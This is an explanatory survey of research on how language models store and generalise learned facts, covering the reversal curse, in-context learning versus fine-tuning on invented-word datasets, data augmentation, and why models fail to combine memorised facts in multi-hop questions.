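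To see how the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal vectors at successive points in a biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the details that came before it, and a question that gives only Forger's name lacks those details. For the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name. Paraphrases may have helped in the news experiment by Ovadia and colleagues for the same reason.

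Attaching the facts to the name did not help the models answer in the reverse direction. In a second set of experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models a person's attributes and asked who the person was. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Using bigger models and 50 times as many people made no difference. The models succeeded only if the training text gave some attributes before the person's name first appeared. Repeating the full name in every sentence wasn't enough, presumably because a model can predict a repeated name by copying it from the previous sentence.

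GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with the new number. Each step follows a direction that appears in the training text.

Longer reasoning can help in a similar way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to think before answering. The models still couldn't recall a reversed fact directly, but they scored well above chance by generating possible answers and checking them. To find the director of "A Journey Through Time", such a model could list directors and recall what each one made, which works only if the list includes Barrington.

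### Training on reversed text

The most direct fix is to put the missing direction into the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, do this automatically by training on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing the order of the words turns the Barrington sentence into "Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne". Another version keeps each name intact, which gives "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington". A third version cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks.

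Keeping names whole matters a good deal, because a model trained to write "Barrington Daphne" still has to put the name back in order. On a test with artificial names, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names, while reversal that kept names whole gave 100% for both.

Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities and tested it on reversed questions:

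| Fine-tuning text | Trained on name first, asked for the name | Trained on description first, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed copies, random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy in the original direction hardly changed. Descriptions are longer than names, so they need the random chunks, and only a long enough chunk keeps a whole description in order.

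Adding reversed copies of the text helped much less in pretraining. It raised the accuracy of a model with 1.4 billion weights from 0.9% to at most 3.6% on questions that named a real celebrity's parent and asked for the celebrity. On standard tests of general ability, the best model trained with reversed copies averaged 48.8%, against 47.5% for a model trained on the same text without them. A model trained with the same computing power on twice as much normal text scored 49.4%, so reversal seems most useful when text is scarce.

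The reversed copy puts the film before its director, so next-token training includes predicting the director from the film, which the original order left out. The model learns this second direction by training on it rather than by inferring it from the first.

### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to get a model to answer in the reverse direction without training it on reversed facts. They randomly paired names into 100 invented couples and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on who each wife's husband was. They then added statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". With these statements, the model correctly named a given husband's wife about half the time. It almost never did so after training on the facts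 alone.

Their explanation can be illustrated with the matrix $Y$ from above. Take one couple, with Alice as $A$ and Bob as $B$, and ignore the words for the relations. Suppose that training has set the forward fact and both identities to 1, and let $x$ be the reverse association, which the training data never mention:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}Y_{A,A}&Y_{A,B}\\Y_{B,A}&Y_{B,B}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

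In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that is low when the columns resemble each other. Here the norm is about 2.24 if $x=0$ and falls to its minimum of 2 if $x=1$, so the simplest matrix that fits the data includes the reverse fact. If the two identities are 0 instead, the norm is lowest at $x=0$ and the reversal curse returns.

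In the real model, the method is fragile. The plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all, and the best result required six copies of each forward fact. Accuracy approached 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers but fell to 10% for names of three tokens. The model also tended to learn a shortcut of copying the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob. The wording that works also nearly states the reverse fact. If the model treats "Alice's husband" as Bob, then "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" means that Bob's wife is Alice.

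### Filling in blanks

Some language models are trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. If the blank falls on Barrington's name, the model has to predict her name from the film, which gives it practice that next-token training doesn't. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model of this kind, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Adding bidirectional training to Llama's fine-tuning raised its score by about 70 points.

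Jeon and colleagues compared newer models, including two masked diffusion models, which write by gradually filling in a text made of blanks. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on facts in one order only:

| Model | Training method | General facts, trained order | General facts, reversed | Parent-to-child facts, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Blanks | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream-7B | Blanks | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
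| Llama-3.1-8B | Next token | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Next token | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Next token | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Dream started out as a next-token model, which may explain its lower score on the general facts. The result for Qwen-3.5 suggests that newer next-token models still have the problem, at least at this small size.

Blanks help a lot even though the film is to the right of the blank in the training sentence and to the left of the answer in a reversed question. Jeon and colleagues show that, in a one-layer model, the film's contribution to Barrington's score is $\alpha\,Y_{A,B}$, where $A$ is Barrington, $B$ is the film, and $\alpha$ is the share of the blank's attention that goes to the film. Word order affects $\alpha$ but not $Y_{A,B}$, so the model can use what it learns from one word order in the other. This holds only if the model doesn't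 mix a token's position into its value vector. In their experiments, one-layer models that did so answered 11.5% of reversed questions correctly, compared with 43.1% for those using the position method common in current models.

### One fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might have formed a single representation of the fact, as a person presumably would. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign of this. They tested BERT-Large, an older blank-filling model, and Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model that they fine-tuned to restore sentences from copies with blanks. On Berglund's celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%. When they repeated the training without ever blanking out the name that came first in the sentence, both scores fell to 0%, so the models had needed direct practice at predicting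 Barrington from her film.

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors when the models answered a fact in each direction. The two vectors were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step between vectors led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The other fact could be entirely unrelated in Gemma, but in BERT it was usually about the same person. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. However, their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link remains possible. Some distance between the vectors is also expected, since one has to produce a film and the other a director.

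This is compatible with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, although they describe the storage as shared. In their model, predicting Barrington from the film uses the same entry, $Y_{A,B}$, in either word order, while predicting the film from Barrington uses a different entry, $Y_{B,A}$. Training with blanks fills in both entries because the blank sometimes falls on the director and sometimes on the film.

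Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, think the remedy is to change how a model represents concepts. They conjecture that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently and entangle it with others. Their design learns to predict internal representations instead of tokens, and it overcame the reversal curse without reversed text or blanks. It generalised better still when they added memory layers that help keep the representations of different concepts apart.

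## Drawing inferences from invented facts: a data-matched comparison

A prompted model has an advantage over a fine-tuned one when its prompt contains little besides the relevant fact, as in the GPT-3 reversal test or after a successful search. Lampinen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Stanford University, removed this advantage. They put the entire training set, or a random sample if the set was very large, into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fine-tuned the same model on the same text. The prompted model then had to find the relevant facts among all the others.

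Most of the questions were about things the text implied but did not state. Gemini generally answered them better with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it, though the gap varied enormously between tests. Fine-tuning often worked better than prompting when the training set also included inferences that a language model had drawn from the text.

### Why the facts are nonsense

Gemini can already answer questions about real facts, such as whether dogs are warm-blooded, so Lampinen and colleagues wrote most of their facts in invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". For their largest collection of facts, they used words of four or five letters built from common English sound combinations, to reduce tokenization problems. On the simpler datasets, they also tested the model with no fine-tuning and no facts in its prompt. It scored near chance, so it couldn't guess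 the answers without the facts.

Invented words also stop a model's prior beliefs from interfering with its logic. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, asked language models and people to judge whether arguments were valid. Both tended to accept an argument with a believable conclusion, even if the conclusion didn't follow. For example, suppose that all students read and that some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, believable as that is, because the essay writers might all be readers who aren't students. A model has no prior beliefs about whether troff are yomp, so it can judge an argument about them only by its logic.

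### The four datasets

The simplest dataset, adapted from that earlier study, contains 100 comparisons like the one about femp and glon. They use 28 comparison words, such as "brighter" and "heavier". Each comparison appears in ten training examples, after an opening such as "Did you know that". In the test, the model chooses between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

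Another dataset from the same source contains 69 syllogisms, arguments in which two statements together imply a third. A training example contains two statements about three kinds of thing, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", but not the conclusion. The test is to choose the correct statement relating yomp and troff. There are six options, because a statement can begin with "all", "some" or "no" and can put either word first. Here the correct option is "All troff are yomp".

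Lampinen and colleagues also used a training set of 3,600 examples with invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. It includes two groups of celebrities, the name-first group and the group that appears in both orders. The test gives a description from the name-first group and compares the probability of the right name with those of three wrong names.

The fourth and richest dataset describes a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones. Each category has one to six properties of its own and inherits those of the categories above it, as dogs inherit warm blood from mammals. Lampinen and colleagues replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. They then generated 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences, mostly short articles loosely in the style of Wikipedia. They included some questions and answers so that fine-tuning wouldn't damage the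 model's ability to answer questions.

Suppose that "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. The four groups of test questions, or splits, then look like this:

| Split | What the training text says | Correct answer in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Gruds are a type of abmes | The same fact in other words, in the same order |
| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
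| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| Category holdout | About gruds, only that they are abmes | Anything that follows from this, such as that gruds are rony |

The syllogism and holdout questions can look identical, but in the syllogism split the articles may contain other facts about gruds that help the model guess, while in the holdout split they give only the parent category. The wrong options are hard to dismiss because each is true of something else. If the articles say that telk are zept, one wrong option might be that gruds are zept.

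### Training and scoring

Lampinen and colleagues generally fine-tuned Gemini for 200 to 1,000 steps, with 8 or 16 examples per step and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. A run of 1,000 steps with 16 examples each would go through the 3,600 celebrity examples between four and five times. They scored the answers by log-probability and didn't show the model the options.

The data match is only approximate. The fine-tuned model could be trained on the same sentence several times, while the prompted model received it once. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents. Lampinen and colleagues shortened it because many facts appear in more than one document and irrelevant material interfered with the model's answers as the prompt grew longer.

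A prompt containing an eighth of the hierarchy's 2,200 documents holds 275 of them. A fact that appears in $m$ documents has a chance of about $1-(7/8)^m$ of being in the prompt, which is 74% if it appears in ten documents and 12.5% if it appears in one. Some questions may therefore have been impossible to answer from the prompt. This would lower the in-context scores, so it can't explain why context did better than fine-tuning.

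### Results on each test

| Test | Random guessing | In context, compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | 25% | Near ceiling, against near zero |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | 50% | Somewhat better |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 17% | Much better |
| Hierarchy, rephrased facts | 25% | Somewhat better |
| Hierarchy, reversals | 25% | Clearly better |
| Hierarchy, syllogisms | 25% | Clearly better |
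| Hierarchy, held-out categories | 25% | Barely better |

The celebrity result is the most dramatic, but the fine-tuned model's score needs careful interpretation. Random guessing should get 25%, and the model did much worse because training had taught it to follow descriptions with the names of the celebrities that appeared in both orders. It kept favouring those names in the test, regardless of the description.

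The follow-up study *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* tried to reduce this bias by adding 120 training examples that asked for a random name from the dataset, so that the model practised producing every name. Gemini 2.5 Flash still couldn't name the celebrity after plain fine-tuning, even with 16 attempts at each question. So the model does lack the reversed fact, although the bias also pushes its fine-tuned score below what guessing would give.

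Context had a smaller lead on the nonsense comparisons, though they also test reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense and put the dataset in the prompt again, the score fell considerably. The difficulty probably comes from finding one nonsense fact among many, rather than from the reversal itself. In the earlier study of reasoning, several older models, including GPT-3.5, were quite accurate on comparisons between nonsense words when the prompt contained just one comparison. Company documents and news articles mostly use ordinary words, so a model may get more out of them in context than these datasets imply.

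After fine-tuning, Gemini scored above chance on the syllogisms, but Lampinen and colleagues think it may have relied on word associations. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may find "All X include Z" more probable because it has seen X near Y and Y near Z. That association gives the right answer here, but not in most other forms of syllogism. For example, some birds are pets and some pets are dogs, but no birds are dogs. The model did much better with the statements in its prompt, as one would expect if it was following the logic more closely.

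On the hierarchy, context helped even with rephrased questions, which ask for facts that the articles state outright. It helped more with reversals and syllogisms, but barely helped with held-out categories, which remained difficult by every method. Subsampling may especially hurt performance on these held-out questions, because if the sample omits the one fact about gruds, the model can't work out an answer from the prompt. Alternatively, the model may have had the fact but failed to connect it with the properties of the parent category. The published comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

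### Reversals that other facts support

Fine-tuning almost completely failed to teach reversal on the celebrities, but on the hierarchy the fine-tuned model answered reversed questions correctly more often than chance. The hierarchy contains related facts that can lead to the same answer. Suppose the training text says that birds include eagles, and the test asks what eagles are. If the text also says that eagles have wings, and the model associates wings with birds, it can choose "bird" without having learned the reversed fact. The celebrity set has no such related facts, so nothing else in it connects "A Journey Through Time" with Daphne Barrington.

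In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with transformers trained from scratch on a larger hierarchy, with 1,100 entities and 11,000 documents. Each question had 64 options instead of four. In one version of the dataset, the associations were strong, and the model answered reversed questions fairly well from its weights alone. In the other, all the options came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right answer and so had similar properties. If every option is a winged animal, knowing that eagles have wings helps little. Performance dropped in this version, which supports the view that much of the apparent reversal was association.

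Scores also fell for models given relevant documents in their prompts, though the advantage of having those documents became clearer. These models had trained on few examples of using one sentence to answer another within a document, so they may never have become good at in-context learning. Gemini had presumably learned to do this during pretraining.

The follow-up study with Gemini 2.5 Flash separated the two kinds of reversal. The researchers called a reversal strict if the model could reach the answer only by inverting the trained fact, and non-strict if it could also get there by combining other facts. The distinction matters in practice because a fact from a well-documented subject often has many related facts that support the same conclusion, while an isolated fact about a new employee or product may have none.

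### Smaller and newer models

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the hierarchy tests on a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, and found that context did worse than plain fine-tuning on some splits, including syllogisms. They attribute this to small models being weaker in-context learners. But models of about this size did very well with retrieved passages in the recall experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, so they may struggle specifically with long prompts full of nonsense. Either way, the advantage of context in this comparison depends on the model's ability to use a long prompt well.

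Both models belong to the same family. Lampinen and colleagues think the results will extend to others, because other researchers have separately found that several models fail at reversal after fine-tuning but succeed in context. That is a reasonable guess about reversal, but it is less secure for the exact ranking of the methods on syllogisms or held-out categories, because the ranking was the opposite on the 8B model.

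The study with Gemini 2.5 Flash tested a model from the same family on a simpler hierarchy, made of 50 copies of a seven-category structure, each with its own invented names. The model had to write out every correct answer to a question instead of rating four options. Even with the augmented training described below, fine-tuned models did poorly in this format until the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the correct ones more probable. Scoring options by log-probability may therefore have made fine-tuning look better in the original comparison than it would to somebody asking the model ordinary questions. Putting the whole training set in the prompt was still the most reliable way to answer strict reversals, both on the celebrities and on a second hierarchy for which the models had been trained only on the facts.

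### Adding inferences to the training data

Because Gemini could draw many of the inferences in context, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write them down and added them to the fine-tuning data. They used two kinds of augmentation.

Local augmentation works on one sentence at a time. The prompt contains instructions to reword the sentence, state anything that follows from it alone, and ignore whether the things it mentions exist. It also includes a worked example, in which "zax are shorter than trillips" is one of the statements generated from "trillips are taller than zax".

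In global augmentation, a model finds connections between documents. The prompt contains the full training set, followed by one document from it and an instruction to state the consequences of that document as explicitly and completely as possible. The model can combine "gruds are abmes" from one article with "abmes are rony" from another and write that gruds are rony. In tests on the hierarchy, either kind of augmentation was better than none. Global augmentation generally did best by a small margin, and the main results use both kinds together.

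Fine-tuning on the enlarged training set raised the score on the celebrity questions to about the same level as putting the information in context. It did better than context on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms, and on many of the hierarchy questions. It even improved answers to rephrased questions about stated facts.

Most of this improvement probably comes from remembering answers rather than inferring them. After local augmentation, the training data can include "glon are less dangerous than femp", the correct answer in the reversal test, so the fine-tuned model only has to remember it, as with training on reversed text. The method is still fair, since the added sentences contain no information from outside the training set, but the higher score isn't evidence that the model has become better at inference.

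The follow-up study, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, supports this reading. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two hierarchies, with 7,140 documents for each, and augmented only one of them. On the other hierarchy, the model did no better than a model trained without augmentation. If augmentation had taught a general habit of reversing or combining facts, some of the benefit should have carried over. The study also attributes the gain on strict reversals in the augmented hierarchy mostly to generated sentences that duplicated the test questions.

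Augmented fine-tuning could beat context even though the added inferences came from a model reading a prompt. One likely reason is that the augmenting model could work on a single sentence or document and write out its reasoning, whereas the model in the test had to rate the possible answers immediately, with everything in its prompt. Another reason, suggested by Lampinen and colleagues, is that fine-tuning makes the nonsense words more familiar. Plain fine-tuning would have had this benefit too, so with ordinary words its disadvantage against context might be even larger.

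Lampinen told VentureBeat that a long prompt needs no training but costs more every time somebody uses the model. Augmented fine-tuning costs more at the start, because a model has to generate the inferences before training, but Lampinen said it works out cheaper if people use the model often enough. Lampinen's workplace example is a company document describing a program as an internal tool for analysing data. An employee is more likely to ask which internal tools can analyse data, which reverses the statement.

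### Splitting documents into sentences

How the training program divides the text also affects what the model learns. Suppose augmentation produces the document "Gruds are a type of abmes. Abmes include gruds." If the model trains on the whole document, the first sentence is in its context window and can help it predict "gruds" in the second, so the loss is already low and the weights change little. If the second sentence is a separate example, the model has to predict "gruds" from its weights alone, and a wrong prediction leads to a larger update.

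Lampinen and colleagues tried two ways of splitting documents. Independent splitting turns a four-sentence document into four one-sentence examples. Cumulative splitting also produces four examples, but the first contains the first sentence, the second contains the first two, and so on up to the full document. They used independent splitting for most of their results.

On the hierarchy, splitting consistently helped when the training data included augmentations, which state the same facts in several ways. Without augmentations, splitting sometimes lowered scores, perhaps because each sentence in an ordinary article is useful context for the others. Lampinen and colleagues therefore left the articles whole for plain fine-tuning on the hierarchy, to compare context with the stronger version of the baseline.

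### Derivatoids

All of these datasets consist of facts. Lampinen and colleagues also ran some preliminary tests with a procedure, a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions. They called the results "derivatoids" because the rules resemble those for taking derivatives in calculus, but they made the rules up so that Gemini couldn't already know them. For instance, $b^x$ becomes $x^b$, and $\sin$ becomes "meep". The rule for a product is

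$$u\times v\;\to\;v\times u+du\times dv$$

where $du$ and $dv$ are the derivatoids of $u$ and $v$. To transform $35^x\times\sin(x)$, one first finds that $35^x$ becomes $x^{35}$ and $\sin(x)$ becomes $\text{meep}(x)$. The product rule then gives

$$\sin(x)\times35^x+x^{35}\times\text{meep}(x)$$

The model received worked examples, either in its prompt or in its fine-tuning data, but never the rules themselves. The test used new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model given exponentials multiplied by polynomials, and logarithms multiplied by trigonometric functions, might then have to transform an exponential multiplied by a logarithm. Lampinen and colleagues scored the written answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the same order in the model's output, so a partly correct expression earns partial credit.

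In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more examples to the prompt made surprisingly little difference, while fine-tuning improved steadily as its training set grew. Both methods handled the new combinations about as well as the old ones, so they seem to differ in how well they learned the rules from a given number of examples. The fine-tuning results are less certain because they come from three training sets of each size, whereas the in-context scores average over 3,000 samples.

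Augmentation worked differently here than it did with facts. Lampinen and colleagues added a short comment before each answer in the training data, identifying the types of function in the problem. For the example above, they noted that it looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. These comments improved fine-tuning on eight examples but had less effect with four. Comments from a language model didn't produce the same improvement, although the researchers hadn't refined the prompt for generating them. Random statements about mathematics didn't help.

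There was also no improvement when the comment came after the answer. The training data contained the same information, but the model had to produce the transformed expression before writing the comment. The comments therefore seem to have helped mainly by giving the model an intermediate step to use while answering. The inferences added to the facts about gruds and glon, by contrast, helped a model that answered immediately.

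## Combining memorised facts, and why it often fails

A multi-hop question requires a model to combine two or more facts. Suppose a model learns that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 (their cells make it) and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The answer to the two-hop question "Which drug targets a protein that embryos express?" is then Mecasermin. IGFBP3 is the bridge entity, meaning that it connects the two facts but doesn't appear in the question.

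A fine-tuned model can often recall both facts and still get this question wrong. Models do much better with both facts in the prompt, as Gemini did with the nonsense syllogisms. Researchers have looked for the cause inside the models and in the behaviour that training rewards, but they only partly agree on what it is.

### Two hops from the prompt and from memory

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models combine memorised facts and facts given in the prompt, using chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" is a chain of two. They switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the models had to answer without writing out any steps. For the memory test, they used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each of its facts. For the prompt test, they stated the facts under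 invented names, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of open models, answered all the two-hop questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. With four hops, they answered at most 12% correctly from memory. Longer chains were also hard when the facts were in the prompt, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 29% at six. The models had learned these facts in pretraining, so the weakness isn't limited to fine-tuning.

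Some two-hop questions are hard even in context. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 labelled points. The same three models correctly named a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task is harder than the one about *Jaws* because the model also has to rule out points it could reach in one step.

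### The knowing–using gap

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied facts that models had just learned by fine-tuning. One set of facts is biomedical and includes the pair about IGFBP3 and Mecasermin, and the other comes from an academic database. The researchers used LoRA to train six models, with one to eight billion weights, on 1,000 facts at a time, written as short questions and answers. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of a sample of these questions, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

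After 50 epochs, the models recalled at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions. Dai and colleagues call these chaining questions and call the difference the knowing–using gap. Larger models did little better than small ones, and the gap was about as wide with 100 facts as with 10,000.

The models did better when Dai and colleagues trained them on the facts for one question at a time and accepted any answer that contained the right name. With LoRA, four small models answered 30% to 33% of the chaining questions correctly. With full fine-tuning, the two Qwen models reached about 60%, while the two Llama models stayed at about 30%. LoRA's constraint on the weights may therefore explain some of Qwen's failures, but it doesn't explain Llama's. Models that learned to answer a chaining question usually did so several epochs after memorising the facts.

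The gap was much smaller for intersection questions, which ask what two things have in common. For example, one might ask which protein carries both Acitretin and Propiolactone, and the answer is ALB. The models trained on 1,000 facts answered 77% to 98% of these questions correctly. ALB is already the trained answer for each drug, so the model only needs to favour an answer it associates with both names and doesn't have to use ALB to look up anything else.

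### Copying a vector from one layer to another

A model that can't answer a chaining question might still contain the information it needs, but in the wrong place. Dai and colleagues tested this with a method they call self-patching. It uses hidden states, the vectors that a model holds for each token after each layer. For the embryo question, the steps are:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save the hidden state of "embryo" after one layer, say layer 20.
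2. Run the model on the same question again, but stop after another layer, say layer 10.
3. Replace the hidden state of "embryo" at layer 10 with the saved one from layer 20.
4. Resume the run through the remaining layers and check the answer.
5. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Patching adds no information from outside the model. If the answer becomes correct, the saved vector must have been more useful in its new position than in its old one. These are the chaining scores with and without patching:

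| Model | Biomedical, unpatched | Biomedical, patched | Academic, unpatched | Academic, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 54.2% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.8% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

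The most effective patches copied a vector from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning stores a new fact in layers that are good enough for direct recall, but that the model answers two-hop questions in its middle layers, which can't use the fact where it is stored. Once a model has memorised a fact, its loss on that fact is close to zero, so further training does little to store it in other layers.

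They also patched the models after each epoch to see when a usable vector first appeared. They did this for 43 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to answer a chaining question. At the moment of memorisation, some patch already produced the correct answer in 63% of these runs, while the unpatched model answered correctly in only 5%. Usable information was therefore often present before the model could use it without a patch.

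The patched scores are an upper bound, because Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so there are 784 pairs, and somebody who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which pair to use. Trying this many pairs will also produce some correct answers by luck. As a control, they inserted the vector from an unrelated question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the biomedical questions from 12.4% to 19.4%. But this control tried only one placement per layer, so it probably underestimates how much luck raised the patched scores.

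A second control is more convincing. In about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised its facts but never learned to combine them, patching the entity's tokens scored 0.64 and patching tokens at a random position scored 0.14, a difference too large to be explained by luck alone.

### Training the middle layers

Dai and colleagues turned their hypothesis into a training method that makes the entity's vector in a middle layer resemble its vector in a later one. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

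$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}}-h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_{\text{mid}}$ is the entity's vector halfway through the layers and $h_{\text{late}}$ is its vector three quarters of the way through. The method treats $h_{\text{late}}$ as fixed, so the second term changes only the layers up to the middle. The training data still contains single facts and no two-hop questions.

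With $\lambda=1$, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. The two smaller Llama models improved by about a fifth, to 10.6% and 15.7%. Recall of single facts hardly changed. The gains are consistent but small compared with what patching could recover, such as 54.2% for Qwen2.5-3B.

The pilot runs also make the explanation less certain. Pulling layer 11 of Qwen2.5-3B towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. If the benefit came from moving late information earlier, the first change should have worked better. Making the layers more alike may help for some other reason.

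Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, proposes a different target for the middle layers. Shi mostly tested replacements for facts that a model had already learned, such as a false statement that gelato comes from Portugal. Given a two-hop question about the capital of the country where gelato originated, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answers "Rome", although it can state the new fact and can name Portugal's capital.

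Shi measured the model's hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase, "the country where gelato originated". Fine-tuning should have moved this state closer to the model's normal vector for "Portugal", but it did not. When Shi replaced the state with that vector, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. So the model could do the second step if it had the bridge in the right form. Shi concludes that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer "Portugal" without teaching it to represent gelato's country as Portugal in an intermediate step.

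Shi's method, called LEGIBLE, trains the phrase's vector to match the one that the original model computes for "Portugal" in the sentence "This is about Portugal". A further term keeps the vectors for other foods and their countries where they were. On 213 questions whose bridge is a newly taught fact, the results were:

| Model | Original facts, no fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Middle layers pulled towards late ones | LEGIBLE |
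|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 11% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 25% | 63% |

With LEGIBLE, the model combined new facts more often than it combined facts it had already learned. Shi counted an answer as correct if the reply to either of two phrasings of the question contained the right name, but the result also held under a stricter score. In a separate test with invented people linked to real places, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model reached 67% when the question named the place directly.

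Dai and colleagues' method did worse than plain fine-tuning in this comparison. That counts against the idea that the middle layers lack a late-layer vector, but doesn't cleanly refute it, because the experiments differed. Shi replaced one or a few facts per training run, and the model already knew the second fact in each chain, whereas Dai and colleagues taught both. Their settings also seem poorly suited to Shi's task. With them, Llama-3-8B retained only 7% of the unrelated facts it had known, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning, and a model that has forgotten so much will probably fail at two-hop questions whatever its middle layers contain.

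### Practice at combining facts

A pretrained model has seen plenty of text in which one fact leads to another. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled what their models had seen by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100,000 invented biographies. The biographies followed the style of Allen-Zhu and Li, and each person had a friend and an enemy. The models learned to answer 97% of questions about single facts but almost none that required combining facts, such as when somebody's friend was born.

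Karmim and colleagues then added combined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text, in nine mixtures of formats. With the best mixture, GPT-2 correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions about people in this group it hadn't been fine-tuned on. For people who appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every mixture. The additions apparently taught the models associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Similarly, adding inferences to Gemini's training data had helped only on the hierarchy they covered.

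They conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining data included combined facts about that person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar pattern but showed that it isn't inevitable. They trained an eight-layer transformer on symbols that stood for entities and relations. It learned all the individual facts but was trained on two-hop questions about only some of them. It eventually answered new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop training, even if the first had not, but never if the second fact had appeared only by itself.

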